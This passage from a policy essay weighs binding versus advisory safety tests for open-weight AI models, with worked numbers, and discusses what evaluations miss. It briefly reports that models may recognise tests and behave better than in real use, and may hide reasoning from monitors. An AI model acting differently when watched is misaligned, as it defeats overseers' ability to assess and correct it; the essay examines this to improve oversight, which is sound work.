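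### Why testers need power

These advantages disappear if developers ignore the results, as Moonshot was free to do with the assessment of Kimi K3.

To illustrate why it matters whether a test is binding, suppose developers want to publish 20 open models, two of which are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models. Developers withhold half of the models that fail if the test is advisory, and all of them if it is binding.

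| Policy | Calculation | Expected dangerous releases |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 2 | 2 |
| Advisory test | 2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) | 1.2 |
| Binding test | 2 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.4 |

Even a perfect advisory test would allow one dangerous release, because developers would still ignore half the warnings. In this example, making the existing test binding prevents more dangerous releases than perfecting an advisory one. Developers may also ignore more than half the warnings, since the least careful developers are probably the most likely to build a dangerous model and to ignore a bad result.

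A binding test would also block some harmless models. If it wrongly failed 10% of the 18, it would block 1.8 on average. A ban that everyone obeyed would prevent both dangerous releases but block all 18 harmless models. Which is better depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do. The test is probably much better for models that help with ordinary fraud, but if a model could help kill millions of people, the average of 0.4 dangerous releases that the test would still allow might be too many. If the test's results for the two dangerous models are independent, there is a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one gets through, and nobody could recall it.

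If a quarter of dangerous models came from foreign companies outside the law's reach, a binding test would leave 0.8 dangerous releases instead of 0.4. A national ban on publication would also miss these models, so this is a reason for international agreement, not for choosing a ban over a test.

### What tests miss

Testers who don't bring out a model's full ability can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Weak elicitation is a problem for all models, but it is worse for open ones. An attacker who downloads a model can spend years trying to bring out dangerous abilities without being noticed, while a closed provider can spot and ban a customer who keeps trying. Tests that include hostile retraining, like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, narrow the gap between what testers and attackers can bring out. Such tests are still rare, and most of the developers that Paskov and colleagues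 reviewed met none of their criteria for evaluating open models.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. Tse and colleagues add that a model may reason at length in ways its final answer doesn't reveal, so they want developers to disclose whether anyone monitors the full reasoning.

This problem is less clearly worse for open weights. Outside researchers can study how an open model works internally, which may help them find behaviour that it hides during tests. The developer of a closed model can instead watch for differences between its behaviour in tests and in real use. The important difference is that once someone discovers hidden behaviour, only the developer of a closed model can retrain or withdraw it for everyone.

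People can add tools and training to a model after its release, and this is the limit on evaluation that most clearly favours closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend a new test whenever a developer changes a model's training, its tools or the way it is released. The developer of a closed model knows when it makes such a change, but thousands of strangers can change an open model and have no duty to tell anyone.

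Tse and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that this will matter more as models grow, because larger models differ more in what they do with and without safeguards. They also report that methods for making a finished model forget dangerous knowledge often hide it instead, and that very little retraining can bring it back. A tester who examines only the released version could therefore wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. Closed models can have the same problem, since some providers let customers retrain them, but those providers can stop offering the service.

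In the illustrative example, suppose better tools later make two of the 18 harmless models dangerous. Even with a binding test, there would then be 2.4 dangerous open models on average, compared with two if there were no test and no new tools. Developers of closed models could test them again and restrict access. Open models can be restricted only before publication, so testers need to leave a margin for improvements they can't yet measure. A larger margin would block more models that would have stayed harmless.
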